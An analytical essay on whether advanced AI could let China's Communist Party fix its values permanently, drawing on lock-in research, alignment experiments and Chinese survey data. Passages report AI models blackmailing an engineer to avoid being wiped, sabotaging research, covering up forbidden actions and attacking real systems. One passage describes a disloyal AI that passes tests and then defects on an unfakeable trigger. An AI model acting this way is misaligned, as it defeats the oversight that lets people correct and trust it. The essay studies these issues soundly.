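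Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) argues that China has overcome limits that autocracies were thought to face. The Party invested in education, let scientists and students travel, and allowed private firms and good universities to develop under its supervision. It often slows access to information or buries it under other material instead of banning it. It also shifted from open violence to selective, early repression. China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index in 2025, ahead of France, Germany and Japan.

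Chinese AI models broadly support the argument, since political control has evidently not kept China from being among the leaders in AI. Kimi K3 was the largest open-source model when Chen and Gu wrote about it in August 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). Size alone doesn't make a model good, but companies around the world have adopted Chinese models because they are capable and cheap, and the best are only months behind the leading American models.

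It is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap is due to politics. Chinese developers have far less computing power and can't buy the most advanced chips. Bequelin also cites China's smaller capital markets and limited ability to attract foreign talent. These factors seem more important than censorship, since a model can write software or prove theorems without an honest account of 1989. But China's success under the present system does not show that political control is harmless, because a freer China might have done better.

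The leadership has acted as though political control holds back growth. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) find that policy has moved back and forth between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong leaders believe China's technology and economy to be. The generative AI rules of 2023, which regulators softened before issuing them, fit this pattern. If control did not hold back growth, leaders would have no reason to relax it when they felt weak.

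Any loss of ability is probably concentrated in history, social science and political analysis. A coding assistant can do without these, but a government needs them to work out why people are angry or whether an allied government is about to fall. The loss would therefore mostly harm the regime's own security work, unless it keeps separate models for that.

More advanced AI could weaken the king's dilemma. At present, new technology comes from people who need to travel, argue and read foreign research, so the Party has to give them some freedom. If AI systems did most of the research, the Party could restrict its scientists much more without slowing progress. The systems would still need access to the foreign work that the Party kept from everyone else.

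## How AI could keep an institution's values fixed

If AI did the work of China's police, officials and scientists, the Party would be harder to remove, but a new general secretary could still use the same AI for different goals. To keep its values fixed, the Party would need an institution that went on pursuing them whoever was in charge. *AGI and Lock-in* describes the steps someone with AGI could take to build one. The method suits almost any values. A government could use nearly the same design to guarantee elections, ban a class of weapons or honour a religion.

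### Storing values in a mind

Founders have usually written down their wishes for later generations. This works badly because no text covers every case, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, about a technology they never imagined.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the values in a mind that can judge new cases, such as a whole-brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. If emulation proves too hard, the founders could train an AI, discuss many borderline cases with it, and give it a huge record of their opinions so that it can predict what they would have said.

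The Party's ban on opposition parties could be hard to apply centuries later. In the year 2400, several million people might form an insurance club that also tells its members which officials deserve complaints. The security textbooks of the 2020s don't settle whether such a club is an opposition party, and officials could read them in whatever way suited them. A stored mind could study the club's rules, question its organisers and give roughly the ruling that the founders would have given. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill extends the argument and compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the US Supreme Court to interpret their constitution.

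### Copying it without error

A scribe who copies a book by hand makes mistakes, and the next scribe copies them too. Computers can avoid this build-up because they store data as discrete numbers, so a machine that detects an error can restore the original data exactly. The simplest way to detect an error is to keep several copies and use the version that most of them share.

Suppose there are three copies, each with a 1 percent chance of being wrong about a particular yes-or-no item, and that their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which has a probability of

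3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³,

where *p* is the chance that any one copy is wrong. With *p* = 0.01, this comes to about 0.03 percent, or one item in 3,400. Five copies would bring it down to about 0.001 percent. Modern error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage. Computers can protect calculations in a similar way, by running each stage on several machines and passing on the most common result. The extra hardware this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long calculations remain affordable.

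This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. An earthquake could destroy all three copies if they were in one building, so an institution would spread them across the world and replace any that it lost. These measures would not fix a mistake in the original, because error correction preserves whatever the founders stored, even if they meant something else. If they trained their judge badly and it misreads one case in a hundred, every copy will misread the same cases and vote the same way, so the error rate will stay at 1 percent however many copies there are.

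### Aligning the AIs that do the work

The stored mind's rulings would have no effect if soldiers, tax collectors and power station operators ignored them, so the institution needs working AIs that share its goal. According to Finnveden and colleagues, these AIs must pursue the goal at least as well as a very capable and motivated human. They can make honest mistakes, which an institution with plenty of backups can survive, but they must never deliberately try to undermine it.

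They think this is easier than the alignment problem AI companies face, for three reasons. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody has to control a superintelligence. The AIs' values need only be close to the founders', since a nearly faithful AI that never hands over power may preserve those values better than a long line of human successors would. And a dominant institution can ban rival AIs, which lets it use slow, expensive safety methods without falling behind.

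The last reason wouldn't help the Party today. Chinese developers are months behind American ones and compete fiercely with each other, so if a company spent years examining each model before using it, the model would be obsolete by the time it was used. The Party would have to solve something closer to the ordinary alignment problem, at least until it no longer had serious competitors.

The institution could also choose between giving each working AI a full understanding of its values and having each AI aim to do what a central interpreter would want. For complicated values, *AGI and Lock-in* leans towards the central interpreter, because an AI that is unsure can ask it, and distant parts of the institution are less likely to develop different versions of the doctrine and fight over them. But one corrupted interpreter could mislead everyone, so the institution might keep several and make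 them resolve their disagreements before issuing a ruling.

### Resets, retests and votes

The most serious technical objection is that a working AI has to learn, and learning might change what it values. Error correction doesn't prevent this, because the AI's values could change even if the computer stored and processed everything correctly. Human values seem hard to separate from habits, intuitions and beliefs about the world, and an AI's may be too.

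The concepts a goal depends on can also change. The Party's charter describes it as the vanguard of the working class. An AI that had learned in 2030 to serve the working class might have no clear way to apply that goal in an economy where machines did nearly all the work. It could decide that the goal now covered the machines, the people who used to have jobs, or nobody.

One remedy is to regularly return each AI to a state that the institution has already tested. An AI that translates documents could start fresh each morning. But an AI working as a diplomat or engineer needs months of accumulated knowledge, so the institution would have less experienced copies supervise its work and approve each important step. The supervisors might not follow every detail, but they could block anything that looked catastrophic.

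For a hard or important decision, the institution could start up many fresh copies of the original judge. Each would receive the evidence in a different order, and the copies would discuss the case and then vote. Finnveden and colleagues describe three signs that learning has changed an AI's values:

- Its wishes plainly contradict what the original version said.
- The original version, after hearing a fair summary of the newer one's reasoning, concludes that it has broken a rule that was never meant to be broken.
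- Its verdict depends on something that the AI itself considers irrelevant, such as which argument it heard first.

The institution could also test AIs in simulations. A disloyal AI might behave well whenever it suspected a test, but testers at least as clever as the AI could find and remove the clues that gave a test away. Some situations are impossible to fake, though. Multiplying two enormous prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product can be practically impossible, so an AI could wait to rebel until someone showed it the factors of a particular number. Testers who couldn't find the factors couldn't simulate that situation. The suggested defences are to supervise an AI closely whenever it meets something new and to read its internal calculations for signs of such a plan.

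If an argument kept changing the AIs' minds and nobody could tell whether this was drift or insight, a cautious institution could keep them away from it. The institution could choose a safe but second-best policy and train simpler systems to recognise the argument and filter it out, much as Chinese censors filter what people see.

*AGI and Lock-in* concludes that an institution with all these options could, more likely than not, practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. This claim is much weaker than the one about copying, which has mathematical support.

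### Defending the whole

Natural disasters are the easier threat to survive. Supervolcanoes and large asteroids endanger humanity mainly because their dust can block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. AIs with nuclear power or several years of stored energy wouldn't need harvests, and biological diseases couldn't infect them.

To deal with human opponents, the institution could in principle assign an AI to watch each person all the time. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching 1.4 billion people around the clock would cost over $120 trillion a year, several times the size of China's whole economy. In the past, the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. A hundredfold fall would reduce the annual cost to about $1.2 trillion, which is still a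 very large sum, but one that a country made much richer by AI could pay.

They doubt that a dominant institution would need to go so far. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power of similar strength, or leaving to found one in space. It might not need to control opinion at all, because people who disagreed with it would have no way to threaten it. They worry most about computer security, because a single hack might do far more damage in a world with one centre of power than in one with many.

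### What MacAskill adds

MacAskill accepts this account and describes other ways values might last. Leaders might stop dying, either because medicine ends ageing or because they upload their minds. He imagines that Stalin could have copied himself in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the army and the police with the copies, so Khrushchev would never have taken power and released the prisoners. However, a leader who lived forever and stayed in office could still change their mind over a thousand years.

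Self-modification could also keep an institution's values fixed. People who could edit their own beliefs and preferences might choose never to doubt their religion or their party, and might also make themselves want to keep that preference. MacAskill expects both fanaticism and social pressure to lead people to do this. In a party whose officials already meet in study groups to discuss the leader's speeches, an official who declined the procedure might have to explain why.

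A government could also design its citizens. MacAskill thinks that most future beings will probably be AIs, whose preferences their makers will choose, and that parents or states may eventually be able to choose human children's preferences too. A dictatorship whose citizens were designed to sincerely support it wouldn't need surveillance. It would even meet the standard proposed by Tang Aijun of the Central Party School, that most of the public should identify with the official ideology. Designing people could also fix values in a free society. If moral progress depends on each generation seeing things differently from its parents, parents could end it by choosing their children's moral views.

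MacAskill's last addition is defence that is stronger than attack. Castles and trenches once gave defenders the advantage, but attackers eventually learned to overcome them. If technology made defences that nobody could ever overcome, even a fairly weak power could hold its territory forever. MacAskill thinks this could happen between star systems. Whoever settled them first might then keep them.

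### Lock-in escape velocity

A government can start before any of this is finished. MacAskill gives the example of leaders who can secure their rule for only 10 years, but use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

The effect is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a regime has a constant 2 percent chance of collapsing each year, a little below the rough average for party regimes. Its chance of surviving 50 years is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 percent, and its chance of surviving 1,000 years is practically nil. Now suppose that the regime gets better at protecting itself, so that the risk falls by 5 percent of its value every year, from 2 percent to 1.9 percent, then 1.805 percent, and so on. The yearly risks now add up to a finite total even if they continue forever:

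0.02 + 0.019 + 0.01805 + … = 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4.

When each yearly risk is small, the chance of never collapsing is close to *e* raised to the power of minus the sum of the yearly risks. Here the sum is 0.4, and *e*^−0.4 is about 0.67, so about two thirds of such regimes would never collapse.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Survive 50 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
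| Stays at 2% | 36% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Starts at 2%, falls by 1% of its value a year | 45% | 13% | 13% |
| Starts at 2%, falls by 5% of its value a year | 69% | 67% | 67% |
| The same, but never falls below 0.1% | 69% | 27% | under 0.01% |

In the third row, nearly all the danger comes in the first 50 years. A regime like that could pass the point of no return long before anyone had the technology for permanent rule. People living at the time would see only a government becoming slightly more secure each year.

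The last row shows that a single danger the regime can't reduce, even one as small as 0.1 percent a year, will almost certainly end it within 10,000 years. All these figures are invented, and no study has found a regime whose risk falls steadily in this way. The yearly risk might also jump, for example if AI put millions of people out of work.

The calculation is about whether a regime collapses, but a regime can survive while its values change. The economist Robin Hanson complained in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that an earlier book by MacAskill used "value lock-in" for different things, and it is easy to confuse a regime's survival with the survival of its values. For values to reach escape velocity, the chance that those in power change their minds would have to shrink in the same way as the chance of collapse. MacAskill's own example of values that might have reached it is a liberal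 one. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds its ideals into AI-enforced institutions, the people who wrote its constitution in the eighteenth century will have shaped the far future.

### Whether training can instil lasting values

AI could keep an institution's values fixed only if someone solves alignment and the institution either dominates the world or holds a share of power that nobody can take away. Current research gives some evidence about the first condition.

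Chinese rules mostly call for testing a model's answers, with banks of questions that it should answer or refuse. An experiment at Anthropic, reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that training on examples of correct behaviour can be a poor way to instil values. The experiment used older Claude models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI assistant learns that an engineer is about to wipe it and finds emails about the engineer's affair, which it could use for blackmail. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

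The developers first trained a model on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, in which the assistant behaved well. The model's rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22 percent to 15 percent. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent. But training on such dilemmas mostly improved the model's results on that kind of test and did little for its behaviour in separate, broader audits.

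Other training carried over much better. In one set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice. Training on these examples cut the rate to about 1 percent, matched the results of 28 times as much training on the dilemmas themselves, and produced the best score on the broader audit. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65 percent to 19 percent, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The benefits of the constitution training also survived later rounds of training.

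In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could still adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they were trained on beforehand. If this holds for political values, a Chinese developer that wanted a model to be loyal to the Party, and not just to refuse reliably, would do better to train it on explanations of Party doctrine, which are plentiful, than on more forbidden questions. But the experiments tried to strengthen fairly ordinary ethical principles, which a model could also have picked up from much of human writing. They don't show that the method would work as well for loyalty to one organisation, especially when human writing contains so many arguments against such loyalty.

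Even after successful training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed. This would worry a founder because it suggests that a model can learn a doctrine thoroughly without fully adopting it, as many Soviet officials did.

Lindsey (2026) wrote *Interpretability team priorities update* for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. He reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An institution that planned to check its AIs by reading their reasoning would therefore be able to check less of it, unless researchers got better at interpreting the models' internal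 calculations.

Developers can influence a model's values, sometimes strongly, but they can't yet do it reliably enough for lock-in. A 1 percent failure rate, though impressive in a stress test, would be alarming in an army. Having copies of one model vote might not fix this, because they are likely to fail in the same situations. The experiments also covered months of training at most, so they aren't direct evidence about an AI that has been learning for a century. But this research is only a few years old, and an institution with AGI could assign millions of AI researchers to the problem.

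### If China is one power among several

*AGI and Lock-in* claims that AI could keep an institution's values fixed for millions of years, but it assumes the support of most of the world's major powers, which the Party doesn't have. MacAskill thinks a single country could still use AI to lock in its values at home, and that the lock-in would last indefinitely if the country later came to dominate the world or could permanently keep its share of power.

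Keeping its values fixed this way would put the Party at a disadvantage in a competitive world. Resets, retests and layers of supervision all use computing power, and a rival that skipped them could use more of its computing power for weapons and research. The Party also couldn't halt technological progress without falling behind, so it would keep facing new situations, when values are most likely to drift.

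Competition between institutions might determine which values last. One reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, asked whether natural selection would operate among immortal institutions that disagreed and fought each other. It probably would if attack remained possible. Institutions whose values helped them grow and win wars would tend to survive, and a Party that wanted to survive might have to adjust its doctrine, as it did when it adopted markets. If defence became unbeatable, this pressure would ease and each power could keep its beliefs, even inefficient ones.

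In that case the world might contain three or four blocs, each with its own values that it would never change. This would still count as global value lock-in. The Party's values would be permanent, but only in its own bloc.

A treaty could produce a similar result without unbeatable defences. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build all their military and police AIs to enforce an agreement between them. For instance, China and the United States might promise never to interfere in each other's political systems. That would give the Party much of the safety it wants without a war. But each side would need to verify how the other's AIs would behave, so the Party would have to let Americans examine the AI that ran its army and police. Leaders who blame domestic protests on foreign subversion would find that very hard to accept.

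MacAskill thinks that even a small lead could become decisive once AI starts to speed up its own development, and that one country or alliance will probably end up far ahead of all others. If he is right, being eight months behind might prevent the Party from locking in any values.

### Moral convergence and unforeseen shocks

Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could preserve even incoherent values by not allowing anyone to examine them. They accept that anyone who thinks about ethics for long enough might reach the same conclusions, wherever they start. If so, an institution that pursued philosophy seriously couldn't fix just any values it liked, because its own AIs would eventually agree with everyone else's. But an institution could refuse to pursue philosophy seriously, though they hope that few would. The Party has more practice at this than most institutions, having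 already told its law teachers to resist whole branches of political theory.

Another objection is that every past order has ended, so some unforeseen cause of change will always turn up. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles into a slot. The comparison shows that constant change now doesn't prove constant change forever, but it gives no reason to think that societies will settle too. The argument that technology could remove particular causes of change is stronger, but it covers only the causes listed.

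*AGI and Lock-in* presents the arguments about copying and defence as solid and those about alignment and drift as less certain. It finds no convincing objection to total stability, but cannot rule out every source of drift. Its confidence is highest for a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because such a civilisation could stop changing altogether. Over billions of years, a civilisation would have to move to other stars, and might meet aliens at least as powerful as itself or encounter undiscovered physics. Leaving aliens aside, the paper still rates it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

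### Feasible and likely

These judgements concern what an institution could do if it tried. Finnveden and colleagues offer a few reasons why someone might try: some past dictators seem to have wanted lasting influence, a society made rich by AI could easily afford stability, and leaders facing a century's worth of upheaval in a few years might need a lot of it to survive. But they also say that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals they could never change themselves.

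MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will have effects that last about as long as civilisation does, and in Forethought's summary he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at over one in three. Neither estimate is specific to China. His main argument about motives is that power helps with almost any goal, so people who have it will usually try to keep it. That describes the Party well, but it better explains why leaders would hold on to power than why they would fix their values. A leader who expects to learn something, or who merely enjoys being obeyed, has a reason to keep the right to change the rules.

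## Which values would be fixed, and how narrow they would be

A leader who gave up that right would still have to decide what the AI should protect. It could be the Party's present doctrine, the wishes of one leader, or the Party's rule, whatever the Party comes to believe. These are easy to confuse today, because Xi leads the Party and his thought is part of its doctrine. But once a later leadership wanted to do something new, the AI's response would depend on which of the three it protected.

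### One reform and three AIs

In one hypothetical case, machines do most of the work in China in 2060, but 40 million people still care for the old and the sick. They are angry about their hours, and the official, Party-controlled unions have done little for them. The general secretary and the rest of the Standing Committee decide to let the carers form independent unions, elect their own leaders and go on strike.

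An AI built to protect the Party's rule would judge a reform legalizing independent unions by whether it threatened that rule. If the AI expected strikes over pay to calm people down, it would allow the unions, however long the Party had opposed them. But it might expect them to become another Solidarity, the Polish union that began in a shipyard in 1980 and was leading a government nine years later. It would then block the reform even if everyone on the Standing Committee wanted it, protecting the Party's rule by overriding the Party's leaders.

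An AI built to protect the doctrine of the 2020s would compare the reform with the doctrine's texts. Document No. 9 treats civil society as a danger, so the AI would probably refuse, even if it forecast that unions would keep the Party in power for longer. But the same doctrine requires the Party to keep Marxism up to date. The reformers could call independent unions the latest stage of Chinese socialism, and the AI would have to decide whether that counted as a valid update. If it accepted every update the leaders proposed, it would no longer be protecting a particular doctrine, but if it accepted none, it would be enforcing a version that the Party's own theorists would consider out of date.

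If an AI is loyal to one leader, the result depends on who he is and whether he is still alive. If he is the sitting general secretary, the AI helps him draft the law. If he died in 2045 and left a large record of his opinions, the AI predicts what he would have said, which might depend on an old grudge against one of the reformers. The AI might even dissolve the Standing Committee if he would have wanted that.

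An AI that protected only the party's rule would leave the most room for change. China could collectivise its farms in one century and privatise them in the next, but no one except the party could ever govern. An AI that protected the party's ideology would leave very little room. An AI that protected one person's values could leave a lot or almost none, depending on whether that person was open-minded or petty.

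### What changed from Mao to Xi

The Party has behaved much more like the first AI than the second. In June 1949, a few months before the Party founded the People's Republic, Mao's *On the People's Democratic Dictatorship* (1949) counted four classes as "the people": workers, peasants, small urban business owners and the "national bourgeoisie", roughly the capitalists who had not sided with the old regime. Mao planned to nationalise private firms later and re-educate their owners. By the Cultural Revolution, which he launched in 1966, he was hunting for capitalists inside the Party.

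Deng rejected that hunt in a speech to Party theorists in March 1979. He said that there was no bourgeoisie within the Party, that modernising the economy now had "supreme political importance", and that anyone who failed to concentrate on it was departing from Marxism. The Communist Party of China gave its formal verdict on Mao's rule in its *Resolution on Certain Questions in the History Of Our Party* (1981). Xi's leadership issued its own resolution on history in 2021, which repeats the 1981 finding that Mao's increasingly grave mistakes caused the Cultural Revolution, according to the South China Morning Post's *Cultural Revolution was a catastrophe and Mao was responsible*. The Party has also admitted private business owners, the people Mao meant to re-educate, since the early 2000s.

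Deng's speech also shows how the Party can change its mind without admitting it. Some officials wanted to uphold "correct Mao Zedong Thought" and drop the erroneous kind. Deng disagreed, saying that Mao Zedong Thought was a scientific system made up of basic tenets. He said Mao had misjudged individual questions, as Marx and Lenin had, but that those misjudgements were never part of the system. An engineer who wanted an AI to protect Mao Zedong Thought would therefore need to know who decides what counts as a tenet and what counts as a misjudgement, which in practice has been whoever leads the Party.

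The Party's position on rival power hardly changed. Mao accepted the charge of dictatorship in 1949 and wrote that the point was to "deprive the reactionaries of the right to speak". In the speech where he put the economy first, Deng also set out Four Cardinal Principles: the socialist road, the dictatorship of the proletariat, the leadership of the Communist Party, and Marxism-Leninism and Mao Zedong Thought. He admitted that the Party had made many errors, but argued that they were no reason to weaken it because its own organisation had corrected each of them. The 8964 Museum, an online museum about the 1989 protests, records that the leadership closed these four subjects to debate and days later banned the Democracy Walls, where people had been putting up political posters. The Party has since interpreted the socialist road loosely enough to allow stock exchanges and billionaires, but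 its own leadership is no more negotiable than it was then.

This flexibility might not survive if AI did the policing, because the earlier changes depended on people whom a more efficient system might have removed. Deng had fallen from power twice in the ten years before he led the turn away from Mao's policies. An AI that screened officials for disloyalty would probably have ended his career the first time. Even if the AI allowed any doctrine compatible with Party rule, the Party might be left with no one to propose a new one.

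On the other hand, AI could change how people live more than markets did, and there is already some demand for change. *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex 2025), a review of survey research, suggests that after Xi an enterprising leader could appeal to well-off citizens who want a more open country, and steer China towards moderate reform. If the past pattern holds, the Party will stay flexible about economics and rigid about power. AI could make that economic flexibility less likely, but it gives the Party no obvious reason to become less rigid about power.

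### Whether repression would ease

If the Party represses people only to stay in power, it might stop once nothing could threaten it. In 1949 Mao described the Party's power as a means to an end. He wrote that once classes disappeared, parties and the state would lose their function and wither away. On whether communists wanted to abolish state power, he wrote, "Yes, we do, but not right now", because imperialism, domestic reactionaries and classes still existed.

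Thirty years after Mao's essay, Deng found it "inconceivable" that the army, police and prisons should wither away while class struggle and imperialism continued. That still left a condition under which they could wither away, but the Party would judge whether it had been met. Today's security doctrine contains no such condition. An AI trained to follow Mao's essay literally might advise the Party to dissolve itself if machines did all the work and the public owned them.

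It helps to write down when a ruler gains from banning something. Suppose he cares only about staying in power. A ban is worthwhile if

*pL* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the activity would bring him down if he allowed it, *L* is what he would lose, and *c* is the cost of enforcing the ban. Very powerful AI should make *p* tiny. If small drones could disable anyone who attempted violence, the police would have much less reason to read private messages, and the Party could put up with protests and rude jokes about its leaders. The blogger Scott Alexander puts the case bluntly in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Xi put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, Alexander argues, and nobody can revolt against someone who controls a technological singularity, so there would be no reason for camps.

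But AI would also make *c* smaller. Suppose *p* is 1 in 10,000, *L* is a million and *c* is 50, with *L* and *c* in whatever units the ruler uses. Then *pL* is 100, which is more than *c*, so he bans the activity. If AI makes a successful revolt a hundred times less likely, *pL* falls to 1. If it also reduces the burden of enforcement tenfold, *c* falls to 5, which is still more than *pL*, so he lifts the ban. But if it reduces that burden a thousandfold, *c* falls to 0.05, and he keeps the ban. Even a ruler with no desire to repress people for its own sake might therefore continue to do so, because enforcement would be so little burden to him.

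A ruler who also values obedience for its own sake gains something from the ban even when he is perfectly safe. He bans the activity whenever that gain, *b*, plus his expected loss from allowing the activity, *pL*, exceeds what he gives up by banning it, *c*. If he is perfectly safe, *pL* is zero, but he still bans the activity whenever *b* > *c*.

Outsiders can't easily tell how large *b* is for the Party. A contributor to the online discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* points out that Xi has restricted video games and boy bands, though neither is likely to start a revolution. But the Party treats culture as a line of defence, so its leaders may see more danger in them than an outsider would. How the Party behaved as it grew stronger is a little more informative. It was far richer and better armed when it issued Document No. 9 in 2013 than in the mid-1980s, when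 it tolerated a wider debate. Other authoritarian governments have also seldom relaxed their control just because they were secure. But none of these governments was ever as secure as advanced AI might make one, so this record can't settle the question.

If some freedom did return, people might be able to criticise a policy but still have no way to change it. That would greatly help someone who now risks prison for writing a poem, but it would do much less for someone who wants a different government.

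A government might also stop using censors because it had designed its citizens to agree with it, as MacAskill imagines in the Forethought essay. A visitor might find no cameras, censors or political prisoners and conclude that the country was freer than China is now. The end of visible repression would therefore be poor evidence that the Party had come to see its rule as a means rather than an end.

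### What narrow values would cost

Life under a permanent Party regime might be comfortable for most people. A government with advanced AI could cure diseases and pay everyone an income, and it would be much less likely to repeat a blunder like the Great Leap Forward. People might mainly miss out on improvements that nobody alive can describe.

Over the past few centuries, many societies have come to take the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and, to some extent, animals more seriously. Few people in 1700 could have predicted all of these changes. If a government had fixed the moral views of 1700, its subjects might have become rich without noticing what was wrong with those views. Today's views, in Beijing or anywhere else, very likely contain mistakes of similar size. People who think there are moral truths will worry that a closed society can't find them, and even people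 who don't may expect others to choose better after hearing more arguments.

Moral progress often depends on people having to defend their views against opponents. MacAskill argues in the Forethought essay that a dictator need never face an opposing view. The dictator could still reflect carefully or give up power, but little would push him to. MacAskill adds that dictatorship loses the benefits of trade between people with different moral views. If one group cares most about wilderness and another about raising large families, they can often divide land so that each gets most of what it wants, provided both have something to bargain with.

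This argument is about a political system, but it can easily become a much weaker argument about Chinese culture. The claim that most moral innovation comes from the West usually rests on impressions, often those of people who have read little Chinese philosophy. Mozi's followers taught impartial concern for everyone more than two thousand years before the English utilitarians. Taiwan shares much of the mainland's heritage and has competitive elections and a lively civil society.

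People outside the ruling group would also have no organised voice. The campaigns against slavery and for women's votes needed societies, petitions and newspapers as well as good arguments, and the Party fears this kind of organising more than anything else. Under Mao, "the people" had rights of speech and assembly, but the Party decided which classes counted as the people "at the present stage". A group it excludes can't easily argue for its inclusion, because it has lost those rights. In future that might apply to Uyghurs, the unemployed or, if they turn out to have interests, digital minds.

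### How much support the Party has

Most Chinese people may want the Party to stay. When researchers ask them directly, around 90 percent or more usually express support. The best-known series of surveys, discussed in The China Project's *Do Chinese people support their government?*, comes from Harvard's Ash Center, which surveyed more than 31,000 people between 2003 and 2016. Every survey Truex has seen that asked about support directly found high levels of it.

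People may not answer such questions honestly. Truex quotes the economist Yasheng Huang, who has found that Chinese respondents sometimes treat a survey as an exam and look for the standard answer. Others may be afraid to say what they think. Truex and a colleague estimate that about 10 percent of citizens are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes to the regime in surveys.

A *list experiment* partly hides each person's answer to a sensitive question. Researchers show one random group three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. A second group sees the same three and a sensitive one, such as "I support Xi Jinping's leadership". If the first group agrees with 1.80 statements on average and the second with 2.45, about 65 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement.

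In one list experiment that Truex describes, support for Xi fell from about 95 percent under direct questioning to between 65 and 70 percent. When the same researchers asked directly about protest, only 8 percent of the people unwilling to protest gave fear as the reason, but the list method suggested that fear kept nearly 40 percent of all respondents from protesting. Hickel's *Support for government in China* collects other experiments, which put trust in the national leadership or government at 62, 66 and 77 percent. An earlier experiment found that direct questions inflated trust by only 4 points.

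These are still majorities, and many elected governments have less support. Truex concludes that the Party has broad support, but far from the unanimity it often claims. He also warns that most of this research uses online samples, which overrepresent young, urban and educated people. He has never seen a survey that properly represented Tibetans or Uyghurs. Some respondents may distrust even a list experiment, in which case real support is lower than these estimates.

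People who oppose the present system don't always support democracy. In research by Jee and Zhang that Truex reviews, about 42 percent of respondents opposed the authoritarian system, but roughly half of those also rejected multi-party democracy. Many of these critics had good state-connected positions and feared losing them. Such people might welcome the independent unions of 2060, or a freer press, and still want the Party to govern.

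Supporting the Party today is also different from consenting to its permanent rule, which none of these surveys asked about. People can back a government because it seems competent and expect to withdraw their support if it fails. Lock-in would take that option away from them and from everyone born later.

It is also unclear whether the Party could buy lasting support with the wealth AI might produce. In *The shadow of social desirability bias*, Li, Lü and colleagues (2026) compared two nationally representative surveys that measured trust in local officials, one with a direct question and the other with a list experiment. Wider social welfare was associated with more trust in the direct answers, but in the list experiment the association disappeared or even reversed. The results for the central government were similar. Generous payments might therefore raise the trust people report in the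 Party without raising their actual trust.

### Compared with whom?

American technology leaders often assume that Chinese control of advanced AI would be worse than American control. Arjun Panickssery's essay *China Derangement Syndrome* quotes several of them, including the investor Marc Andreessen, who warns of a "much darker Chinese vision". Panickssery considers the fear that China would use AI to overthrow Western governments unfounded, but he distinguishes it from the possibility that China would only make its own regime impossible to overthrow. Even if he is right about Western governments, a Chinese regime that could not be overthrown would be enough to fix the Party's values for over a billion people.

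#### The United States

The best argument for American control is that the country can change direction often. A contributor to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* points out that American voters would get several chances to change the government while AI was transforming the economy. They might even turn the United States into a socialist state that still called itself capitalist, the reverse of what China did after Mao. Courts, journalists and whistleblowers could also expose mistakes that Chinese officials would hide.

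This advantage lasts only while those institutions do. It might be as easy for a president with an obedient AI army to ignore an election as for a general secretary to forbid one. A reader commenting on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?* (2026) objects that people imagine "democracy" in charge of American AI, when whoever held office at the time would control it. American dominance thus looks better mainly because its values would have been debated more before they were fixed, which depends on not fixing them too early.

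The essay is ambivalent about who should win. It judges each country by how it shares the wealth it already has, and predicts that American AI would entrench an oligarchy. It also cites a Gallup poll in which both countries had a negative net approval rating worldwide. It argues that China is more willing to slow AI down for other goals, citing court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI and China's refusal to buy Nvidia chips that Washington had allowed it to buy. The refusal is weak evidence because, as the essay acknowledges, Beijing wants to build up its own chip industry. The larger argument is that a party obsessed with keeping power would be quicker to stop an AI that threatened to take it. If uncontrolled AI is the main danger, this could outweigh the harm of locking in quite narrow values.

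#### The egalitarian case for the Party

Some people prefer the Party because they expect it to share wealth more widely. They argue that the gains from higher productivity in the United States have gone mostly to the rich for decades, while the Party is at least nominally communist and has campaigned for "common prosperity". If AI produced enough for everyone, it could make what Marx promised possible.

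Critics in the same discussion reply that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism" and has preferred to stimulate the economy by investing in industry rather than giving households money. He might be more generous if AI made such payments more affordable. But equal shares would last only as long as the Party wanted them, since citizens whose work it no longer needed would have little bargaining power.

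#### Companies, or many powers

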